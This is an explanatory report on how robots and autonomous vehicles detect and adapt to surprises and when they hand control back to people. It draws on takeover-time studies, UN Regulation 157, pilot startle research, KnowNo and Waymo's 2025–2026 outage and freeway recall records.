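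*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) applied the idea to Cassie, a two-legged robot, and trained the policy further with the imperfect estimates it would receive in use. Cassie then walked on foam and slippery ground. It also towed a load, which was a real test of the situation in the rope and sack example.

When the four-legged robot crossed the oil, two of its eight numbers changed and stayed changed while the ground was slippery. An engineer could use such a change as a health signal. But the numbers have no labels such as "slippery", and the robot gives no warning when it is outside its training range. An operator who sees it walking normally may not realize how close it is to the limit of what it can handle.

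### Searching for a repair to the model

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, a planning program that can look for the part of its world model that is wrong. Its model lists actions, events and continuous processes separately, so a repair can change how a ball falls without affecting how it bounces.

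HYDRA simulates its plan and compares each expected state with the observed one. The inconsistency score is the average distance between them, with less weight on later states because small errors accumulate. Suppose a robot should be at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m after one, two and three seconds, but is at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 m. With weights of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, the score is

(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.73 × 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.16.

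If the score is above a threshold, HYDRA tries changes to the model, simulates the same plan with each change and keeps the one that gives the lowest score. Here, moving the assumed starting point back by 0.1 m lowers the score to 0.08, while reducing the assumed speed by 0.1 m/s lowers it to zero, so HYDRA would change the speed. If no single change is enough, it tries combinations.

Unlike the drone, HYDRA searches for the parameters to change. But in Mohan and colleagues' example, the repair adds a fixed amount to a number, and the designer decides which numbers can be repaired. A structural mismatch would remain if none of the permitted repairs could express it. The designer also sets the threshold by hand for each task.

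Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA in simulations of balancing a pole on a cart, a version of Angry Birds, and Minecraft. They report that it adapted quickly to some types of change. HYDRA also reacts to unknown objects by shooting a bird at them in Angry Birds and picking them up in Minecraft. Learning about an object this way is safe in a game, but it would be dangerous with a real drum of solvent.

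A model made of learned rules can change its form. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) stops learning once it performs well and starts again if the same rule makes a wrong prediction twice in a row. If a rule fails by chance on 1% of its uses and the failures are independent, two failures in a row will occur only about once in 10,000 uses. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) explores using language models to repair planning models.

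### Choosing a new goal

Sometimes the right response is to change the goal instead of the model. *A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* outlines goal-driven autonomy, in which the software changes its goal once it has an explanation for the discrepancy.

Suppose the warehouse robot expects aisle 4 to be clear and finds boxes on the floor. Ordinary replanning would send it down aisle 5. A goal-driven robot might conclude that a rack is collapsing, postpone the delivery and block the entrance to the aisle until a person arrives. That would be much safer if the explanation is right, but a nuisance if someone is unpacking boxes. Because the explanation determines the goal, a goal-driven robot depends more on a correct diagnosis than the walking robots do.

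### DARPA's tests with hidden changes

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIL-ON, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. Six teams designed surprise changes and kept them secret from the ten teams that built the AI systems, so that the developers could not prepare for them. The tests included image recognition and several games, and by the end each system had to handle eight types of change in three settings as well as a military one.

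For detection, the programme measured how often a system raised an alarm only after the change, how often it raised one too early, and how long it took. For recovery, it compared the system with a baseline that could not adapt. Two of the measures were:

- reaction performance: the system's score after the change, divided by the baseline's score before it;
- task improvement: the system's score after the change, divided by the sum of both scores after it.

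Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before a change and 30% after it, while the adaptive system wins 60% after it. Reaction performance is then 0.75 and task improvement is 0.67. Task improvement can be misleading on its own. If the adaptive system won only 10% of its games after the change and the baseline won 2%, task improvement would rise to 0.83, even though the adaptive system had lost most of its ability.

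Holder and colleagues summarize the lessons of three evaluations but do not list detection and recovery scores. They found that recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that identifying the type of change did not help much with adaptation. Some systems coped without adapting because their methods did not rely on whatever had changed. That is enough if the robot only has to finish its task, but it means the robot's owner cannot treat good performance after a change as evidence that the robot detected it.

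### Surprise as a measure of learning

*Mutual Information Surprise*, a 2025 preprint that Yinsong Wang and colleagues published in a journal in August 2026, argues against treating surprise as an anomaly. A system that explores new territory will get unusual readings even if nothing is wrong, and if it discards them, it can't learn from them. The researchers therefore ask whether the system is still learning from new observations.

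Their score uses mutual information, which measures how much an input x reveals about an output y:

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(y | x) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the input. Suppose a robot uses ten commands equally often. If each command always produces the same distance, and no two commands share a distance, the mutual information is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the distance does not depend on the command, the mutual information is zero.

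The software estimates this from the first n observations, estimates it again after m more, and subtracts the first result from the second. If the true mutual information has not changed, the difference should lie, with probability at least 1 − ρ, within

ln((n + m)/n) ± √(2m ln(2/ρ)) × ln(n + m)/(n + m).

For n = 100, m = 20 and ρ = 10%, the limits are about −0.25 and 0.62 nats. Their midpoint is above zero because, with few observations, the estimate tends to rise as data accumulate. A result below the lower limit suggests that learning has stalled or the data have become noisier. A result above the upper limit suggests less noise, very rapid exploration or a new kind of output.

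The reaction depends on where the change comes from:

- If the variety of inputs has changed, the system explores more or less than before.
- If the relation between input and output has changed, the software splits in two. One copy keeps the old data and the other the new data, and both continue. The software drops the first copy to have another surprise of this kind.
- If new outputs explain most of the change, the system carries on as before.

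The robot chooses between the first two reactions at random, with the odds weighted toward the larger change. Splitting would suit the mopped warehouse floor, since the robot could keep its dry-floor model until it is clear whether the floor will dry.

In a simulation, ten mobile sensors mapped pollution on a grid of 2,500 cells while new sources kept appearing. The researchers added their policy to four existing methods of choosing where to measure, which reduced the mean squared error by 24% to 76%. The original methods remained worse even with 25 sensors.

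The comparison with a rival alarm, which added up Shannon surprise and discarded all earlier data once the total passed 2.3 nats, is less convincing. Two observations with a likelihood of 0.3 each are enough to pass that threshold, so the alarm went off constantly and made the errors much larger. CUSUM avoids this by comparing each reading with what a healthy system would produce, but the researchers did not include it.

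The test assumes that m is much smaller than n, but the policy tries values of m up to half of all the data. The test's 10% error rate applies to a single check, and the policy makes many. This may matter little in practice, since the policy stopped intervening when the simulated pollution settled down.

The larger problem for robot health is that a fault can leave mutual information unchanged. If a robot always covers 0.8 m instead of 1.0 m, the distance still depends on the command as closely as before. The test may detect the change while old and new data are mixed, because the same command then has two results. But a robot that has slipped since its first drive will look healthy, so it still needs an ordinary residual check.

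A related question is how much a system should forget after a surprise. Samin, Walton and Bencomo (2025), in *Surprise! Surprise! Learn and Adapt*, studied this in a simulated data network that learns what its own adaptations do. The share of a learned belief that the software resets is

mS/(1 + mS), with m = p/(1 − p),

where S is the surprise and p describes how changeable the surroundings are. If p is 0.1, a surprise of 1 resets 10% of the belief and a surprise of 9 resets half of it. Engineers choose p by trying several values in each scenario, which they can't do for a situation that nobody has considered.

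### The X-15 accident of 1967

On 15 November 1967 the test pilot Michael Adams died when his X-15 rocket plane broke up on its way back from the edge of space. Its adaptive controller, the MH-96, adjusted the gain, which is how strongly the control surfaces react to errors. A plane needs large control movements in thin air and much smaller ones in dense air. The MH-96 kept the gain as high as possible and was supposed to lower it when the controls began to oscillate.

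An electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the controls. The plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin into a dive, then began to pitch rapidly up and down. The controller did not lower its gain enough as the air became denser, and the forces tore the plane apart. Adams probably also contributed to the crash by misreading an instrument, and he may have been disoriented.

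In 2010, Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky used later control theory to reanalyse the flight. When the MH-96 was designed, engineers could not yet prove that such a controller would remain stable. In simulations of a severe control failure, a controller of the MH-96 type lost control of the plane, while a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof kept it under control. This result suggests that the danger came from the MH-96's form of adaptation rather than from adaptation in general. But the researchers already knew what kind of failure to test, and a proof covers only the conditions it assumes. Rohrs and colleagues showed that a small omission from the model can violate those conditions and lead to instability.

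### Signs that adaptation is failing

Small residuals are poor evidence that a robot is healthy if the robot has just adapted to reduce them. Three other signs are more informative.

The first is a pattern that remains in the residuals after adaptation, as with the rope and sack. The software should therefore compare residuals by direction, load and place, even when the average looks good.

A parameter near its limit is also a warning. The limit may be physical, such as a motor at full power, or the edge of the range engineers have tested. If they tested the warehouse robot with up to 30% wheel slip, an estimate of 35% may be accurate, but nobody has checked that the robot can still stop in time. The robot should report the estimate even if its predictions are perfect.

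Finally, a robot may have to adapt repeatedly. Suppose its monitor raises a false alarm about once in 28 hours, and each alarm triggers a new estimate of wheel slip. False alarms alone would produce three alarms in an eight-hour shift only about 0.3% of the time. The sequence of estimates may also help identify the cause. Values of 5%, 10% and 15% suggest that a wheel is working loose, while values that jump between 0 and 20% suggest that the model lacks a condition, such as the type of floor. If a wheel is working loose, the robot should stop while the slip is still small enough to stop safely.

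## Studies with people: what happens when control is handed back

A robot that cannot repair its own model can carry on regardless, switch to a fallback or call a person. Calling a person makes sense when

robot's chance of failure × cost of failure > person's chance of failure × cost of failure + cost of asking.

The person's chance of failure depends on how much time they have. Asking them causes a delay and interrupts their other work.

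Suppose the warehouse robot is carrying glass toward a busy junction when its residuals start to grow. A crash would cost £1,000 and an interruption £5. The robot alone fails 5% of the time. A person fails 1% of the time after having time to read a briefing, but 10% of the time if the request comes two seconds before trouble. Stopping costs £20 in delay and carries a 0.5% risk that a forklift hits the robot.

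| Option | Chance of failure | Expected cost of failure | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 5% | £50 | £0 | £50 |
| Ask early | 1% | £10 | £5 | £15 |
| Ask two seconds before trouble | 10% | £100 | £5 | £105 |
| Stop | 0.5% | £5 | £20 | £25 |

The robot should ask the person to take over if there is time and stop if there isn't. A late request is the worst option, even though the person is much better at the task than the robot. Handing back control is better than carrying on only if the person's chance of failure is below 4.5%. If stopping were more dangerous, as in a motorway lane, with an 8% risk of a crash, it would cost £100 and the robot's best choice at the last moment would be to carry on.

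The 5% is the weak point of this calculation. If it comes from the robot's world model, a surprise is a reason to distrust that estimate. A better estimate is how often the robot has failed after similar surprises. If that failure rate were 15%, carrying on would cost £150 and even the late request would be better than carrying on, although stopping would still be best.

### How long drivers take to respond

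Most measurements of how people take back control come from conditionally automated cars, in which drivers can do something else until the car asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this subject. It cites an analysis of 520 cases from the literature, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s and averaged 2.72 s.

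That average is a poor basis for design, because it is an average of averages and the distribution has a long tail of slow drivers. Another dataset covers 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, and each manufacturer's mean time fell between 0.83 and 3.10 s. These takeovers happened in test drives, where drivers are supposed to watch the road, so they are weak evidence of how quickly someone watching a film would respond.

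Researchers also disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some measure the time until the driver's hands reach the wheel. Others measure the time until the first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel by more than about 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The review favors the second definition, partly because the time to reach the wheel changes little between easy and difficult situations and may be mostly reflex.

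A driver's deliberate input may still be wrong. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore treats reaction time, the driver's own rating and the quality of the driving as separate results.

### Seven seconds in a simulator

Many experiments give drivers 7 s of warning. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested how well this works with 57 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway until it was 7 s from a crash scene. It then beeped, and the driver had to change lanes.

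Each person did this nine times, with 0, 10 or 20 other vehicles per kilometre and a mental task at one of three difficulty levels. The task was to watch a moving blue box and press a button when its position matched the current target position or the position one or two steps earlier.

Heavier traffic made drivers brake and steer more sharply, come closer to a collision and feel less safe. The mental task also brought them closer to a collision, and it made them less satisfied with their driving, but it did not significantly change how sharply they braked or steered. A monitor that detected only hard braking would therefore miss some of the harm from distraction.

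The researchers also looked at the time left after a driver's first deliberate input, which they call the takeover buffer. Driving was best with a buffer of 5 to 6 s, and they recommend designing for that. But every warning lasted 7 s, so drivers with that buffer were those who reacted within 1 to 2 s. Because this compares fast drivers with slow ones, it does not show that a slow driver would do equally well with a longer warning.

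An experiment in the review provides better evidence. It compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 s, and 4 s was the shortest that kept collisions within a preset limit. Adding the average takeover time of 2.72 s gives a warning of about 6.7 s, but a driver who takes 6 s to react would need 10 s of warning.

Drivers in the simulator generally wanted more than 7 s. Their preferences fitted

preferred warning = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s,

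or about 8.5 s for someone who takes 2.72 s. Nobody crashed, so the experiment measures comfort and safety margins, but it cannot supply the person's chance of failure that the decision rule needs.

A very early request has drawbacks too. According to the review, drivers may take it for a false alarm because they see nothing wrong. The review describes an inverted U, in which results improve with more warning and then get worse, but it does not calculate where the peak lies. The studies it covers recommend anything from 5 to 15 s of warning, and in one of them older people preferred 45 s to 15 s.

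Ideally, the car would predict how long its current driver needs to take over and make the request that far in advance. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) find in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* that predictions still account poorly for differences between drivers in experience, cognitive ability and physiological response.

All of this assumes that the car detects the problem early enough. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, researchers drove two real cars into situations beyond the limits of their automation. On average, one car alerted the driver 0.56 s before drifting out of its lane, and the other 0.47 s before. With so little time, drivers have to notice the drift themselves.

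### What the UN rules allow

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane without supervision at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

When the car needs the driver, the regulation requires the following:

1. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car asks early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does not respond. For anything unplanned, it asks as soon as it detects the problem.
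2. It keeps driving while it waits, and makes the warning more insistent within 4 s.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car brings itself to a stop, but no sooner than 10 s after the request. After a severe failure it can begin this fallback at once.

The 10 s is the minimum wait before the fallback, and danger can arrive sooner. If a load falls off a truck 3 s ahead, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. This is safer than relying on the driver, but the car must still be able to drive during the handover. At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed covers 361 m in those 10 s and needs another 163 m to stop at the regulation's normal braking limit of 4 m/s².

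Under the regulation, when a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a takeover request, automated driving ends only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The car must also switch off films and games on its own screens when it makes the request.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the new regulation as number 185. The regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after sale.

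Officials expect the global rules for self-driving cars to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. A July document from the United Nations (2026) lets a country opt out by giving notice. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a separate agreement, which does not oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals.

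### When the person is surprised too

A situation that surprises the robot may also surprise the person who takes over. If the robot's designers never considered the situation, they probably did not train its operators for it either. A 1% failure rate measured in ordinary takeovers may therefore greatly underestimate the rate when the robot most needs help.

*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 26 professional pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each flew eight short scenarios in a simulated small twin-propeller plane. Two were normal flights. In the others, an engine failed, a flap stuck, cargo broke loose, lightning struck, the main display went black or a false stall alarm sounded.

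While they flew, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 s and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers compared the pilots' reaction times in flight with those measured on the runway. After each flight, the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they had been, on scales from 1 to 5. Startle is the jolt from something sudden and threatening, while surprise is the response to something unexpected that is hard to explain.

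Each extra point on the startle rating slowed reactions by 49 ms (95% interval roughly 15 to 83 ms), a difference of about 0.2 s between the bottom and top of the scale. The surprise rating had no significant effect. The engine failure slowed pilots by a further 257 ms compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for both ratings. The share of numbers pilots answered correctly also fell by about 25 percentage points. More experienced pilots slowed down less.

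The experiment supports the first half of the argument, since pilots rated faults such as the blank display as highly surprising, but it supports the second half only weakly. This may be partly because the analysis removed the average differences between scenarios, and with them much of the variation in surprise. Across the eight scenarios, pilots reacted more slowly to the more surprising ones (correlation 0.72), but those were also more startling, and some required more work at the controls.

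The task also measured how much attention pilots had to spare, by having them click for odd and even numbers. A study of hand-backs needs to measure how long pilots take to work out what has failed. The pilots were also already flying by hand, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had to take over from an autopilot and diagnose a fault at once.

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem called the automation conundrum. The more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to know what is going on when it fails. A robot that rarely asks for help may therefore get worse help when it does ask.

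### Robots that ask before they act

A robot that can wait does not need to hand over its controls. It can ask a question and then carry on by itself. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) developed a well-known method for this, called KnowNo, in *Robots That Ask For Help*. It is for robots that use a language model to interpret instructions, and it works as follows:

1. The language model lists several possible next actions, and the software adds the option "none of these".
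2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The software discards every option below a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which the failure detectors for robot arms also use. Suppose engineers have 99 past tasks with known answers and want the correct option to remain after step 3 at least 85% of the time. They sort the probabilities that the model gave to the 99 correct answers and use the 15th lowest, say 0.20, as the threshold.

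Suppose someone tells the warehouse robot to take "the barrel" to bay 3, and the robot sees two barrels. It assigns a probability of 0.55 to the blue barrel and 0.38 to the red one, so both remain candidates and the robot asks which one to take. If there were only a blue barrel, with a probability of 0.93, the robot would go ahead without asking.

If the person always chooses correctly and the robot carries out the choice properly, the robot succeeds in at least 85% of tasks on average. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated the sequence as a whole, because a rate of 95% per step would fall to 77% over five steps.

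A robot could meet the guarantee by asking for help every time, so the number of questions matters as much as the success rate. If a robot is right 60% of the time on its own and its target is 85%, it must ask in at least 25% of tasks, even if it asks only when it would have been wrong. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo met its targets with 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

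Later work has concentrated on reducing the number of questions. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP*, also had the software check whether each action was possible and safe in the scene. In their real-world tests, this cut requests for help by over a third compared with earlier methods, at a success rate of 70%. *Introspective Planning* (2024) separately counts unnecessary questions, which a success rate alone does not show.

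These methods deal mainly with unclear instructions, but a broken expectation is harder to turn into a question. A robot can list the two barrels it might have to fetch. When a 0.7 m drive breaks its expectation, the right answer may be "there is a rope tied to your back", which is not on its list. A "none of these" option at least lets the person say that the answer is missing. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks resemble the 99 old ones, so it does not hold in an unconsidered situation.

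### One person and many robots

Robots become much cheaper to run if one person can look after several. A traditional estimate of how many is

number of robots = 1 + (time a robot can work alone)/(time a person needs to help it).

If each robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can look after ten robots, provided they take turns needing help. In a study of people controlling several drones, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) also counted the time that vehicles spend waiting, including the time before the operator notices that one needs help. This lowered the estimates of how many vehicles one person can control by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening.

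Waiting time also rises steeply as the person gets busier. Suppose requests arrive at random, one every two minutes on average, and each takes an average of one minute to handle, with wide variation. Standard queueing theory then gives an average wait of one minute. If false alarms raise the number of requests by 60%, the average wait rises to four minutes.

The formula also assumes that robots run into trouble independently. A power cut or a snowstorm can surprise all of them at once, which is how Waymo's remote staff became overloaded. An operator that needs one person for ten robots on a normal day therefore also needs a fallback that all ten can use at the same time while they wait.

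### How false alarms change the response

People also respond less to alarms that are often false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were correct.

This could undo most of the benefit of a good detector. In the earlier example, a monitor caught 70% of a robot arm's failures, but only 28% of its alarms were correct. A supervisor who responded to a random 28% of the alarms would catch only about 20% of the failures.

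False alarms can do more damage than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that misses mainly made people watch the raw data more closely, while false alarms also made them slower to respond to alarms and less careful when there was no alarm.

False alarms do not always have this effect, though. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 collision warnings from air traffic control centres, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but there was no sign that they ignored real ones or responded late. They often acted before the warning sounded. They could see the aircraft for themselves, so they could check whether a warning was real. A supervisor who sees only a red light cannot do this, so the robot's false-alarm rate matters much more.

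### Controls, questions and plans

A request for help can take three forms, which make different demands on the person.

| Request | What the person must do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Take the controls | Understand the situation and steer at the same time | A rushed or wrong manoeuvre |
| Answer a question | Choose between options, or reject them all | The right answer is not among the options |
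| Approve a plan | Check every step and notice what is missing | Approving a bad plan |

People can miss problems in a plan they are asked to approve, even though approval looks like the easiest task because it takes a single click. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight simulated descents in which the automation proposed actions for their consent. Each descent contained a conflict, such as an instruction that the automation was about to carry out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They missed it most often when the automation did more than they expected.

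These results come from different machines and tasks, so they support only rough time limits. With less than about 3 s available, the robot should use its fallback without asking anyone for help, since the average driver has barely touched the controls by then. With 3 to 10 s, it can ask a person who is already in position to take the controls, but it should keep driving and have a fallback ready. A remote operator who first has to open a video feed will rarely be quick enough.

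Once the robot has stopped safely, or has at least half a minute to spare, it should usually ask the person a question. The person then supplies the fact the robot lacks and does not have to steer. Asking for approval suits decisions that can wait several minutes, such as a new route around a closed part of the warehouse, because the person has time to look for mistakes. If the robot has stopped and has no workable option of its own, it is still useful for the person to take the controls, as in the supervisor demonstrations with the boxed-in robot.

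### What to tell the person

Naming a cause in the report is risky. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 52 studies and noted that even trained roboticists often cannot tell from a robot's symptoms what has gone wrong. A message such as "wheel slip detected" could send someone to look for a wet floor when the rangefinder is faulty. The review's own list of ways to describe a failure includes its severity, how often it occurs, the conditions in which it occurred and the symptoms. For a surprise, a report should contain:

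- what the robot expected, what it measured and how large an error is normal;
- which sensor took the measurement, and whether an independent one agrees;
- when and where the surprise occurred, and whether it has happened before;
- what the robot has already changed, including any parameter it has adapted;
- what it needs from the person, by when, and what it will do if nobody answers.

For the warehouse robot, the message might be: "Moved 0.7 m instead of 1.0 m (normal error 0.1 m). Same shortfall on three of the last five drives, all in aisle 4. Floor camera agrees with rangefinder. Cause unknown. Stopped; will stay stopped. Please check the floor and wheels." An operator can read this in about 15 seconds, which is fast enough because the robot has stopped. A driver with only a few seconds to react needs the action first ("Brake: obstacle ahead"), and the explanation can wait until the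 car has stopped.

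## Records from deployed fleets: robotaxis and spacecraft

Robotaxis that run the same software on the same streets are surprised by the same things. Waymo's fleet had two opposite problems like this within eleven months. During a power cut in December 2025, its cars sent so many requests for human help that staff fell behind and cars stood still in traffic. In the spring and autumn of 2026, its cars drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed.

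### Too many requests in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But confirmation requests spiked, and the backlog left some cars waiting long enough to add to the traffic jams. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes the cars as frozen.

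Engineers had prepared the cars for dark traffic signals, and Waymo says the confirmation requests had worked well in smaller outages. The company had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars, and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

Waymo suspended its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Its longer-term fix was to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense because all the signals were dark for the same reason, so most of the questions could be resolved by telling the cars about the power cut. The fix will not help when something other than a power cut surprises many cars at once.

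The figure of 7,000 crossings is little help in judging the jams, because Waymo did not publish how many requests there were, how many cars stopped or how long they waited. If 2% of the crossings had involved a long wait, stationary cars would have blocked junctions 140 times.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticized both the cars' behaviour and the company's lack of openness. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that a car counts as level 4 on the industry's scale of automation if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe resting place while it waits for advice. If it instead pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 may be more accurate, meaning that the car relies on a person to take over.

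Smith wrote his main comments before Waymo published its explanation, and offered several possible causes. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, or they might have rejected every suggestion from the remote staff. He also suspected poor handling of the queue, because some robotaxis were blocking others. In that case, the order in which staff answer requests matters, because helping the car at the front of a line may free five more behind it.

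### How a shared surprise fills a queue

Suppose 20 people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach a person. If arrivals then drop to 10 a minute, the staff need almost seven more minutes to clear the backlog.

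A staff of 20 can seem generous if cars run into trouble independently. Suppose the fleet has 1,000 cars, and on an ordinary day each has a 1% chance of sending a request in any given minute. That makes 10 requests a minute on average, enough to keep five people busy, so 20 people can handle 40. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is about 3. More than 40 requests in one minute would be over nine standard deviations above average, and should happen less than once in a million years.

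A power cut might raise every car's chance of sending a request to 6% a minute, which gives the 60 requests in the example. The spare staff are there for when several cars happen to need help at once, and they are not enough when one cause affects every car.

Hiring ten more people would stop this queue from growing, but an outage twice as large would overwhelm them too. Sharing each answer with the whole fleet works better. If the power cut darkens 200 junctions and the staff confirm each one once, they have 200 requests to answer, or five minutes' work. The company could also have cars pull over before they send a request, so that a backlog would delay passengers without blocking the road.

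A queue also changes when a car should ask for help. In the hand-back decision rule, each request cost a fixed £5, but in a backlog each request also delays every car behind it.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

In the freeway incidents, the cars kept going when they should have stopped or stayed out, the reverse of what happened in the power cut. Much of the evidence comes from recall filings, which manufacturers write and send to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update.

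Waymo's June filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) describe the events from the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Events | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | One car, then five, drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to recognize closures |
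| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June, resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco | Stopped freeway driving nationwide about a week later |

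Shortly after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another Bay Area freeway. According to Rivers, it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from testing or operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars' repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway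 operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November. The one for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

The other recall followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

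### Failures that come in clusters

The table contains 24 closed-lane events, and at least 15 of them happened on three days. This clustering is unsurprising because the cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a set of cones, the next to arrive will probably misread them too. A fleet can therefore fail together without sending its staff any requests, and it can also overload them by sending too many.

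Clustering also has an advantage. If someone notices the first car in a closed lane, a message to the rest of the fleet could keep the next six out. A company has no equally direct way to keep one human driver from repeating another's mistake.

Clusters make it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Eight events occurred in the 37 days before the November update, or about one every 4.6 days. If they were independent, a repair that did nothing would still be followed by five days without an event about a third of the time. Waymo would need 14 days without an event to reduce that chance to 5%, or 28 days if the eight events came from only four closures.

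Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, had already criticized Waymo's quick repairs in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall. He lists three problems that continued after Waymo put a first remedy in place: driving into floods, passing stopped school buses and entering construction zones. He argues that it is hard to keep cars away from hazards by tracking their locations, since the company will not know about every hazard.

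The autumn events support his criticism. Three cars entered closed lanes three days after the November update, although by Koopman's account Waymo had already had months to study the problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the school-bus problem the same month, and according to Claims Journal most of those violations happened after Waymo deployed its fix.

### What the filings give as the cause

According to Waymo's June filing, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. A car that does not recognize the zone has no reason to slow down or request help, so it needs better detection. If the car recognizes the zone but responds badly because it gives another hazard priority, it needs a better rule for choosing between dangers.

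According to the filing, the cars in the Phoenix events did not recognize the ramp closure signs. For the seven cars in May, the filing does not rule out either fault. The form has separate fields for the cause and for any warning that can occur, but Waymo left both blank in the version it sent to NHTSA on 17 June and in the amended version of 2 July. The filing therefore does not show whether any monitor on the cars raised an alarm.

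*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November filing, which refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This suggests that recognition was still at least part of the problem after the June repair.

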